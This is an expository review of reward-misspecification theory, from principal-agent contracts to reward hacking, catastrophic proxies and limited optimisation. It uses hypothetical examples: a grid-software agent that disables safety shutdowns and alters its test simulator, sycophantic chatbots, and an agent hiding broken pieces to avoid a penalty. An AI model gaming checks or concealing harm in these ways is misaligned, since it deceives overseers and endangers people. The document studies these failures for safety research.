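A designer can often measure only some of what matters. A school, for example, can test basic skills but has no good measure of curiosity. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores have argued that it leads teachers to neglect creative thinking and teach only what the tests cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of an employee with several tasks and shows when the critics are right.

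### An employee with several tasks

In the model, the employee chooses how much effort to put into each task. These efforts, $t$, cost the employee $C(t)$ and bring the employer a benefit $B(t)$, which the employer may never observe. The employer has noisy measurements of some of the efforts and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured unit.

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for an hour spent on basic skills is

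$$\alpha_1=B_1-d\,B_2,\qquad d=\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of one more hour on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The subscripts on $C$ denote second derivatives, and their ratio $d$ is the number of hours of higher-order thinking that one more hour on basic skills displaces. So the bonus should equal the value of the extra hour minus the value of what it displaces. If an hour on basic skills is worth 1 and an hour on higher-order thinking is worth 2, the best bonuses are:

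| Hours displaced by one hour on basic skills | Best bonus |
|---|---|
| −0.25 (each kind of teaching makes the other easier) | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 |

A bonus for good test results can therefore be too high even if the test is perfectly accurate. If the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero, because random variation in pay is a further drawback.

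In some cases the best contract has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. They assume that the contractor finds an hour spent on either one equally burdensome, and that the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all effort away from detail. With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the time is divided, and so is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. This could explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common.

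Employers can also restrict competing activities, assign the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, or let the worker own the result. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profits. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because franchisees have their own reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value, which a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect.

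### Agents with no costs of their own

A program doesn't get tired or bored, but its resources are limited. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) replace the employee's effort costs with a fixed budget, such as the computation available for a task. Whatever the agent uses on the measured qualities of its work is unavailable for the others, so the displacement result still holds.

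The case for weak incentives doesn't carry over to an agent that only maximises reward. Dividing every reward by ten leaves the best policies unchanged. A fixed wage corresponds to a constant reward, under which all policies tie. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and follow the employer's wishes when indifferent, so their teacher still teaches on a fixed wage. A pure reward maximiser has neither reason to teach.

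Weak incentives make sense again if the agent has tendencies of its own, as a language model does after learning from human writing. Wang and Huang use a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for how far the reward drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to a version of the designer's objective that the agent has absorbed. Suppose the agent divides one unit of resources between $x$ and $y$, the utility is $u=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, and the reward is $\sqrt{x}$. The agent maximises $\lambda r+(1-\lambda)u$:

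| $\lambda$ | $x$ | $y$ | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wang and Huang prove that whenever $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent never spends more than the ideal amount on an unmeasured quality, and utility falls short of the best possible. This result depends on the designer giving some reward, although they call it inevitable. With no reward, the agent in their model would spend its whole budget exactly as the designer wants. Like the fixed wage, this works only if the agent's own tendencies already match the utility.

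Wang and Huang also expect evaluations to cover a shrinking share of what matters as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. Running five checks per tool would then cover 91% of the needed checks with 10 tools, but only 10% with 100. This assumes that no single check covers many interactions at once. A test of whether the finished program works, for example, can reveal mistakes in how the agent combined its tools without examining each pair.

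### Attributes that the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that is given a reward but not the utility. The world state is a list of $L$ attributes, and the utility increases with each of them. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can be at the same time, and each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The reward depends on only some of the attributes. The agent keeps changing the world, by any feasible route, until the reward approaches its maximum.

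In the example with $u=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ and $x+y=1$, an even split gives a utility of about 1.41. If the reward is $x$ alone, the agent ends at $x=1$ and $y=0$, where the utility is 1, because as long as some $y$ is left, the agent can give up a little of it and use the resources for more $x$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this result to every attribute that the reward omits. If the process settles down, each of these attributes ends at its lowest possible value.

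Compared with an even split, the designer loses about 0.41, which is the most they can lose as long as the agent uses all the resources. If $\ln y$ replaces $\sqrt{y}$, the agent's behaviour and the resource constraint stay the same, but utility is about −3.6 when $y$ is 0.01 and −12.8 when $y$ is a millionth. It falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero, so the designer's loss is unbounded. Under the logarithm, having no $y$ is infinitely bad, as having no water might be.

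Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that utility is finite at every point, so in their model the loss can grow without limit only if an omitted attribute can keep falling. This isn't enough by itself. Suppose each attribute adds 1 to utility for every unit above zero, and the agent again maximises $x$ subject to $x+y=1$. The final utility depends on how much each unit below zero costs and on how far $y$ can fall:

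| Cost of each unit below zero | Lowest $y$ is 0 | Lowest $y$ is −10 | Lowest $y$ is −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −9 | −99 |

In the first row, the agent gains an equally valuable unit of $x$ for each unit of $y$ it gives up. In the second row, shortages reduce utility by more than the extra $x$ adds, so the final utility keeps falling as the limit on $y$ gets lower.

In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when an agent given any increasing reward that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any given level, if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens if and only if, for every number $c$, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least $c$ form a *compact* set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its boundary. The set is defined without the lower limits on attributes. When it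 is compact, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the resource constraint or has utility below $c$. In the first row of the table, the set is an infinite strip, so the condition fails.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. Utility rises to 20 as all four attributes reach 5, but the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start. An observer who watched only the first part of the process would have thought the reward was good.

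### Which omissions are harmful

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is too weak a condition because it doesn't guarantee any harm at the actual lower limits. In Neth's example, the utility is $x+y$, the constraint is $2^x+2^y\le20$, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the reward is $x$. The agent ends at about $x=4.25$ and $y=0$, so utility falls if both attributes started at 3 but rises slightly if both started at 2.

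The compactness assumption is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a minimum. If utility can't fall below −100, then every state that satisfies the constraint has a utility of at least −100. The set of those states is unbounded when we ignore the lower limits, so it isn't compact. But an agent can do serious damage even when utility has a minimum.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

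- *Minimal Balance*: in every state that is best for the utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest value.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its lowest value now, and every possible state in which it is at its lowest value is worse than the present.

The agent pushes all omitted attributes to their lowest values. If Minimal Balance holds, the reward's optimum therefore differs from the utility's, so the alignment condition fails. If Actual Balance holds, the agent eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. Both balance conditions hold in the square-root example if the agent starts from an even split.

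If Minimal Balance fails, leaving an attribute out can be harmless. Suppose $u=x+2y$, neither attribute can be negative, and $x+y$ can be at most 5. Rewarding $y$ alone leads to $y=5$ and $x=0$, which also maximizes $u$, because each unit of resources adds more to $u$ when the agent spends it on $y$ than on $x$.

These results also assume that the agent can always trade one attribute for another. Real agents choose actions, and an action may raise several attributes together. In the tutoring example, rewarding test results was safe until the tutor could drill pupils on last year's questions. More capable agents will probably find more ways to raise what the reward measures without raising what it omits, so a reward that worked for one agent may fail for a more capable one.

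### Every attribute, with the wrong trade-offs

Neth objects that a reward can simplify the utility without leaving anything out. For example, a designer who cares about two things but doesn't know how much weight each deserves might give them equal weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't cover such rewards.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the attributes model to *tradeoff proxies*, which are rewards that increase with every attribute the designer cares about but may trade them off differently from the designer's utility. An agent that maximises a tradeoff proxy ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states from which it can't raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible attribute values are bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads a strong enough optimiser to a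 utility of $\eta$ or less exactly when some point on the frontier has a utility of $\eta$ or less.

In the square-root example, the worst point on the frontier has a utility of 1, the same as when the reward omits $y$ altogether. A simple reward is enough to lead there:

| Reward | $x$ | $y$ | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x+0.9y$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x+y$ | any split | any split | 1 to 1.41 |
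| $\sqrt{x}+0.5\sqrt{y}$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

Optimizing the second reward produces no $y$, even though its weight on $y$ is nearly right. The fourth reward has much less accurate weights but does better, because its diminishing returns mean that neglecting $y$ completely is never optimal. For a designer unsure of the weights, getting the diminishing returns right may matter more than getting the weights right.

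Wang and Huang explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users, in a similar way. The reward may count both accuracy and user satisfaction but give too much weight to satisfaction, because human raters can't always tell a pleasing mistake from an uncomfortable truth.

Including every attribute does rule out some bad outcomes. In the example, no reward that increases with both attributes leads to $x=y=0$, the worst state. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if there is a state that, compared with each other state, is strictly better on some attribute and strictly worse on another. They consider this condition unnatural. They also stress that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The harm depends on how the attributes compete for resources. If the constraint were $x^2+y^2=1$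 instead of $x+y=1$, maximizing the reward $x+0.9y$ would give a utility of 1.680, compared with a maximum of 1.682.

### How people deal with gaps in contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Nobody can write one for most jobs, so employers rely on agreements with gaps. They argue that gaps in rewards are also routine and largely unavoidable.

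Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop, or whether the peas may be rotten. People leave gaps because they don't think of every possibility, or because it costs too much to work out and write down what should happen. A term may also be useless because a court couldn't verify whether someone had broken it, much as a designer can't reward what they can't measure. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide.

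Shared norms and institutions fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. One day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it might lead to a claim for damages, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

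Penalizing broken vases would fix only this case. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that AI systems learn to predict which actions a community would condemn in a given situation, and treat such condemnation as a penalty. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls their work mostly a conceptual framework.

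Part of this proposal now looks easier than it did in 2018. A language model trained on human writing can usually predict that people would be upset about a broken vase. But this knowledge affects what the model does only if its training gives it an incentive to avoid upsetting people. Predicted condemnation could also be a poor reward, because an agent that expects people to object only when they find out can avoid the penalty by hiding the pieces. A person with a conscience feels guilty even when nobody knows. To reproduce this, the agent would need to predict what people would think if they knew everything it had done. Even then, a community's norms may give little guidance about outcomes decades away.

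Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest a partial version of letting the worker own the result. An algorithm that tags photographs on a social network could earn reward for its tagging accuracy and the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose reward for bad publicity. Offensive mistakes would then reduce its reward even if nobody had thought to penalise them. The extra measurements add information about what people value, but they are incomplete too. To give the agent full ownership, the designer would have to use $u$ itself as the reward.

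### Limiting side effects and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to keep the agent from changing any attribute that the reward omits. If the reward is the true utility with those attributes fixed at their present values, every gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. Suppose that $x$ is 0.1, $y$ is 0.2, and the remaining resources are unused. With $y$ fixed, the agent raises $x$ to 0.8, and utility increases from 0.76 to 1.34. However, the designer may not have listed every attribute that the agent has to leave unchanged. Penalising all changes to the world would protect the unlisted attributes, but it would also penalise many changes that the designer wants.

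The second remedy is to update the reward as the world changes. This doesn't help against an agent that might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. In that case, the only way to guarantee that utility won't fall is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as needed to raise the rewarded ones. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from spending a little more of the limited resources on it. Rewarding the most sensitive attributes then improves utility, at least for small changes.

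In the square-root example, the scarcer attribute is the more sensitive one. If $x=0.1$ and $y=0.9$, the designer should reward $x$ until both reach 0.5, and then stop the agent. With more attributes, this method may stop short of the optimum, but combining the two remedies can reach it. At each stage, the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, using the correct trade-off between them, and the agent leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose three attributes share one unit of resources and utility is the sum of their square roots:

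| Stage | Attributes | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.600 |
| After balancing the first and third | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.712 |
| After balancing the first and second | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.728 |
| Limit | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.732 |

The proof assumes that returns don't increase, that resource costs don't fall as an attribute grows, and that the compactness condition holds. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up, and must not resist the updates.

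Neth points out that these methods require the designer to measure every attribute at some stage and to know how much each contributes to utility. A designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth also considers a less demanding strategy. The designer knows only whether utility is rising or falling, stops the agent when it falls, and looks for a better reward. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, since utility may fall from the start. It can also be hard to tell whether the agent caused the fall.

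The main difficulty with long-run outcomes is delay. Suppose $x$ starts at 0.2 and $y$ at 0.8, and each week the agent moves 0.01 from $y$ to $x$. Utility rises from 1.34 to 1.41 over 30 weeks and then starts to fall. A designer who sees changes in utility 26 weeks late stops the agent when $x$ is about 0.76 and utility has fallen to 1.36. With a delay of 50 weeks, no $y$ is left by the time the designer sees utility start to fall.

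## How accurate a reward must be before its optimum is safe

A designer who can't correct the reward while the agent works has to make it accurate enough in advance. One kind of accuracy is always sufficient. Suppose that for every policy, the expected return $J_r(\pi)$ is within $e$ of the expected utility $J_u(\pi)$. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward and $\pi_u$ is the best for the utility, then

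$$J_u(\pi_r)\ge J_r(\pi_r)-e\ge J_r(\pi_u)-e\ge J_u(\pi_u)-2e.$$

The agent therefore loses at most $2e$. For example, if the reward is off by at most 0.01 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, then $e$ is at most 1 and the loss is at most 2. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 per step, the maximum possible total is 100. If the best policies beat all others by more than $2e$, the alignment condition holds exactly.

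This argument holds only if the reward is accurate for every policy, including ones nobody has thought of. Designers usually know something weaker, such as that the reward was right in most of the states they checked.

### Rewards that never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues ask when an agent can increase its reward without risk of lowering utility. They call a reward and a utility *hackable* if one policy has higher expected reward than another but lower expected utility, and *unhackable* otherwise. Policies that tie on either measure don't make the pair hackable, so a constant reward is unhackable with every utility.

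In a variant of the household robot example, each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the owner gives the robot a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, this reward is unhackable, because any increase in reward means at least one more clean room upstairs, and neglecting the kitchen lowers the owner's utility by at most 1. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the other two rooms.

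Neither unhackability nor the alignment condition implies the other. The unhackable reward above fails the alignment condition because skipping the kitchen ties for the highest reward. The earlier reward of 1 per room, for rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 3, satisfies the alignment condition but is hackable.

The unhackable reward also stops being unhackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the kitchen has a utility of 1 and a reward of 0. Cleaning the whole house with probability 1/6, and otherwise cleaning nothing, has an expected utility of 0.5 and an expected reward of 1/3. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the reward while lowering the utility.

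Skalse and colleagues prove their first theorem for any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. If a reward and a utility are unhackable on such a set and neither is constant there, they rank all the policies in the set in the same order.

The proof is short if the agent can choose at random between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one. Let one policy be best for both objectives and another be worst for both. Mixing them in different proportions gives every level of utility and reward in between. Any third policy therefore has the same utility as some mixture and the same reward as some mixture. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the third policy on one objective and worse on the other, as in the kitchen example. If the pair is unhackable,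 each policy must therefore match the same mixture in both utility and reward, so the two objectives rank all policies identically.

Restricting attention to good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies whose return is within some small amount of the best contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one.

In their second, more encouraging theorem, Skalse and colleagues state that for any utility and any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable reward that isn't constant and whose ranking of the policies differs from the utility's. Gradually rotating the utility towards its negative yields one. Two policies must tie before they change places, so the reward at the first tie treats as equal at least two policies that the utility ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

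*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Suppose the robot can clean the whole house every day, on a random half of days, or never. Any reward then favours more cleaning, favours less cleaning, or makes all three policies tie. The first tie in the rotation is therefore among all three, so no useful simplification exists. The correction is minor because sets of policies are rarely so limited.

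The guarantee for finite sets is also limited. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues found that rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, a designer can make only one pair of policies tie without making all four tie.

Errors in a model of the world can mislead an agent too, even if its reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a result like the first theorem for agents that plan with an inaccurate model, and then asks how large the disagreements can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$, and $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. The model and the real world can then never rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than

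$$\frac{h(h-1)\delta}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.001$, this limit is 0.9% of the largest possible return when the discount factor is 0.9, 9% when it is 0.99, and 50% when it is 0.999. The bound is tight, so a model that is good enough for short-term planning may be useless for long-term planning.

### One wrong state

Unhackability is stricter than most designers need, since it rules out even trivial disagreements between reward and utility about how to rank poor policies. Cross and colleagues consider only the end point of optimisation. They call a reward *catastrophic* if utility falls to its lowest possible level as the agent becomes able to concentrate on the states with the highest reward.

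In their finite model, each state of the world has a utility and a reward between 0 and 1. The designers can guarantee that the two differ in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If no state has a utility of exactly 1 and $\beta$ is large enough to allow a single wrong state, a reward can meet this guarantee and still be catastrophic, because a reward of 1 for the worst state makes that state the optimum.

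Their example is a junction where two trains approach and an agent controls two switches. The trains can both go straight, one of them can turn, or both can turn and crash:

| Switches | Utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The reward is correct in three of the four states, but its optimum is a crash. Twenty on/off switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so a reward could be correct for more than 99.9999% of them and still be highest for the worst one.

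The result is milder if some states are perfect, with a utility of 1. If the utility takes at least three values, a catastrophic reward has to be wrong in all the perfect states and at least one other. With 50 perfect states out of 1,000, the error rate must be at least 5.1%. But a single error is still enough to break the alignment condition, because a terrible state with a reward of 1 ties with the perfect ones.

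In the continuous model, a state is a point in a cube, and utility and reward vary continuously between 0 and 1. The designers guarantee that, for a state drawn from some probability density, utility and reward differ by more than $\alpha$ with probability less than $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that for every utility and every positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, some catastrophic reward meets this guarantee.

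Suppose the state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the utility is $x$. Let the reward fall from 1 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.001, then rise in a straight line to 0.99 at $x=1$. This reward differs from the utility by more than 0.01 only in the first thousandth of the range, but its optimum is $x=0$, the worst state. A designer who checked 1,000 random states would miss the spike 37% of the time, and would miss a narrower spike more often.

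### How many bits a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* has a stronger result, which concerns average performance rather than such spikes. It applies to an agent whose reward carries too little information about the utility. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

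In the paper's model, the designer sets the reward without knowing the environment, and the agent then optimises it with full knowledge. The *mutual information* $I(u;r)$ measures how many bits of information the reward carries about the utility. If the designer communicates only through a message of fixed length, the message must have at least that many bits. The bound depends on three other quantities:

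- $v$ is the safety threshold. An expected utility below $v$ counts as catastrophic.
- $b$ is the *primordial* level: the average utility that results when a capable agent maximises the best reward chosen without any information about the utility or the environment, plus half the standard deviation of that utility.
- $p$ is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about by trying, averaged over environments.

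The threshold lies above $b$ but no higher than what a policy chosen without information can achieve. Marklund and colleagues explain the gap using the example of a humanoid robot. If an untrained network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

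If the utilities of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and independent of which outcomes are attainable, a reward whose optimum meets the threshold must satisfy

$$I(u;r)\ge\frac1p\left[v\log_2\frac vb+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right].$$

As a simple case, suppose that every outcome is either safe, with utility 1, or unsafe, with utility 0, and that a random 1% of outcomes are safe. Sort all outcomes at random into a million groups, and suppose that the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so for the agent's choice to be safe half the time, the reward must rank a safe outcome first in about half of all the groups. The expression in square brackets is the number of bits per group needed to raise the success rate from 1% to 50%. Learning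 about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the designer needs that many bits for each of the million groups.

Marklund and colleagues compare the reward to a contingency plan. It has to identify more than one safe outcome, because any single outcome may turn out to be impossible. If each outcome on a list is attainable with probability $p$, the agent has to check $1/p$ outcomes on average to find an attainable one.

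With $v=0.5$, $b=0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bracket is about 2.33 and the bound is 2.3 million bits. That is 290 kilobytes, about the size of a text file of 50,000 words. A comparison between two options provides at most one bit, so a reward learned only from comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. This is expensive but hardly prohibitive. Other values give very different answers:

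| Primordial level $b$ | Attainability of one in a million | Attainability of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 kilobytes | 92 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | 290 kilobytes | 290 gigabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

The conclusion that a safe reward is out of reach depends heavily on how small attainability actually is. The primordial level has little effect because it enters through a logarithm.

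The bracket measures how rare safe outcomes are, not how long it takes to write one down. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its description. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But for the bracket to reach a terabyte with $v=0.5$, safe outcomes would have to be as rare as a fair coin landing heads 16 trillion times in a row. This is conceivable if an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, since random data almost never look like the records of a working company. However, a short rule could exclude most of the outcomes that look like random data, and the independence assumption doesn't allow for short rules.

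### When good outcomes resemble one another

Independence means that knowing the utility of one outcome doesn't help predict the utility of any other. Real preferences are not independent, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will probably dislike one on Tuesday too.

Marklund and colleagues model generalisation by dividing the outcomes into cells. Utility is constant within a cell and independent between cells, and the agent knows the cell boundaries. The same formula then holds with $p$ as the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this barely helps, because in a deterministic environment where similar outcomes are attainable under the same conditions, a cell is no more attainable than any single outcome in it.

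The size of the bound depends mostly on this last assumption. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability 0.001. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the cell's attainability is 0.001 and the bound is about 2,300 bits for the values of $v$ and $b$ above. If they are attainable independently, at least one is attainable with probability 0.63, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits. A capable agent often has many ways to achieve the same result, so independence may be closer to the truth for a broad goal such as keeping the power on.

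However, the outcomes that satisfy a broad goal rarely all have the same utility. For example, an agent could keep the power on by cutting off hospitals or by taking control of the government. Dividing the cell finely enough to separate these cases makes each part less attainable. The bound therefore does not determine how much a designer has to specify, which depends on how broad a description of the outcome can be while still excluding the terrible ways to satisfy it.

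The other independence assumption is doubtful too, because the current state of the world reflects what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of oxygen. People need about as much of it as the air contains, because they evolved breathing that air. Past human activity has also made many attainable futures better than random ones.

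That paper replaces the two reference points in the bound with two that are easier to interpret. The *baseline value* is the expected utility if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the utility of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences. Suppose these values are 100 and 0. A robot that breaks a vase might lower utility to 99.9, which is harmful but not catastrophic. An agent that lowers it to 10 has undone most of what makes the present state good. A malicious agent could do even worse, but the concern here is an agent that destroys what people value while pursuing something else.

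### Possible failures and likely ones

Like the result on tradeoff proxies, the theorems about hackable and catastrophic rewards show only what is possible. Cross and colleagues say the spike in their continuous proof isn't natural, and they expect most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate how likely a catastrophic reward is, they would need a probability distribution over the rewards that training produces. An obvious candidate is a distribution that favors simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

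Skalse and colleagues similarly concede that their definition counts a complex policy with low reward and high utility as evidence of hackability, even if an agent is very unlikely to learn it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They suggest that future work should weight disagreements between reward and utility by how likely they are to arise during training. They advise treating learned rewards as a way to produce a policy in a safe setting, and validating the policy before deploying it.

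The information bound is harder to dismiss in this way because it concerns expected utility. If its assumptions hold and the reward carries too few bits, the average result is catastrophic however cleverly the reward is chosen. A critic has to reject an assumption, such as independence, or the premise that the agent optimises fully.

According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2022) hand-wrote proxy rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Pan and colleagues chose these proxies to study failure, so the figure probably overstates how often carefully written rewards fail.

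### Optimising less

An agent that doesn't optimise fully may never reach a bad optimum. Suppose that the grid operator starts with a *base policy* that imitates human engineers. Half the time it leaves the code alone, and half the time it fixes a fault. Once in a million times, it disables the safety shutdowns:

| Behaviour | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | 0 | 0 |
| Fix a fault | 1 | 1 |
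| Disable the shutdowns | 3 | −100 |

One way to limit optimisation is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each of its behaviours. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the base probability of each behaviour by $e^{kr}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number $k$ measures the strength of optimisation, and a weaker penalty means a larger $k$:

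| Strength $k$ | Chance of disabling the shutdowns | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2.6 | 0.03% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 4% | 1.08 | −3.2 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 3.00 | −99.9 |

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the utility. If some of these policies may turn out to be better than others, for any positive number of bits there is a reward with at most that much information that, when optimised at the right strength, does better than the random choice. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how a designer could find the right strength without observing utility.

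Another way to limit optimisation is to use a *quantilizer*, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues recommend. It ranks behaviours by reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of what the base policy might do. No behaviour can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. In the grid example with $q=0.1$, the chance of disabling the shutdowns rises to one in 100,000, and utility is 0.999. With $q$ at one in 100,000, the chance is 10% and utility is −9.1.

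This guarantee depends on the base policy. If human engineers disable the shutdowns one time in a hundred, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ may do it every time. The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive steps separately with $q=0.1$ could make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. The limit applies to good behaviour too. If the base policy would cure cancer once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ would do so at most once in a hundred billion.

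A limit on KL divergence protects less, because it can let a rare behaviour become much more likely. A quantilizer with $q=0.37$ has a divergence of 1 *nat*, the unit for natural logarithms, and makes a one-in-a-million behaviour at most 2.7 times as likely. Other policies with the same divergence can raise that behaviour's probability to more than 9%.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for what KL-penalised optimisation does to utility. With expectations taken under the base policy,

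$$\text{change in expected utility}=\operatorname{Cov}\left(u,\ \frac{e^{kr}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]}\right).$$

Utility rises if the behaviours that optimisation favours tend to be good. If the reward overrates a behaviour by $N$, the formula gives that behaviour $e^{kN}$ times the weight it would have under a correct reward. For an error of 2, this factor is about 7 at $k=1$ and 22,000 at $k=5$.

A designer can estimate the covariance from samples of the base policy's behaviour, before any training. In their experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than a thousand samples per prompt. The estimate for utility requires someone to judge the samples, and it can miss rare disasters. In the grid example, a thousand samples would have only a 0.1% chance of including a disabled shutdown. If they included none, the designer would predict a utility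 of about 0.99 at $k=5$, where the true value is −3.2.

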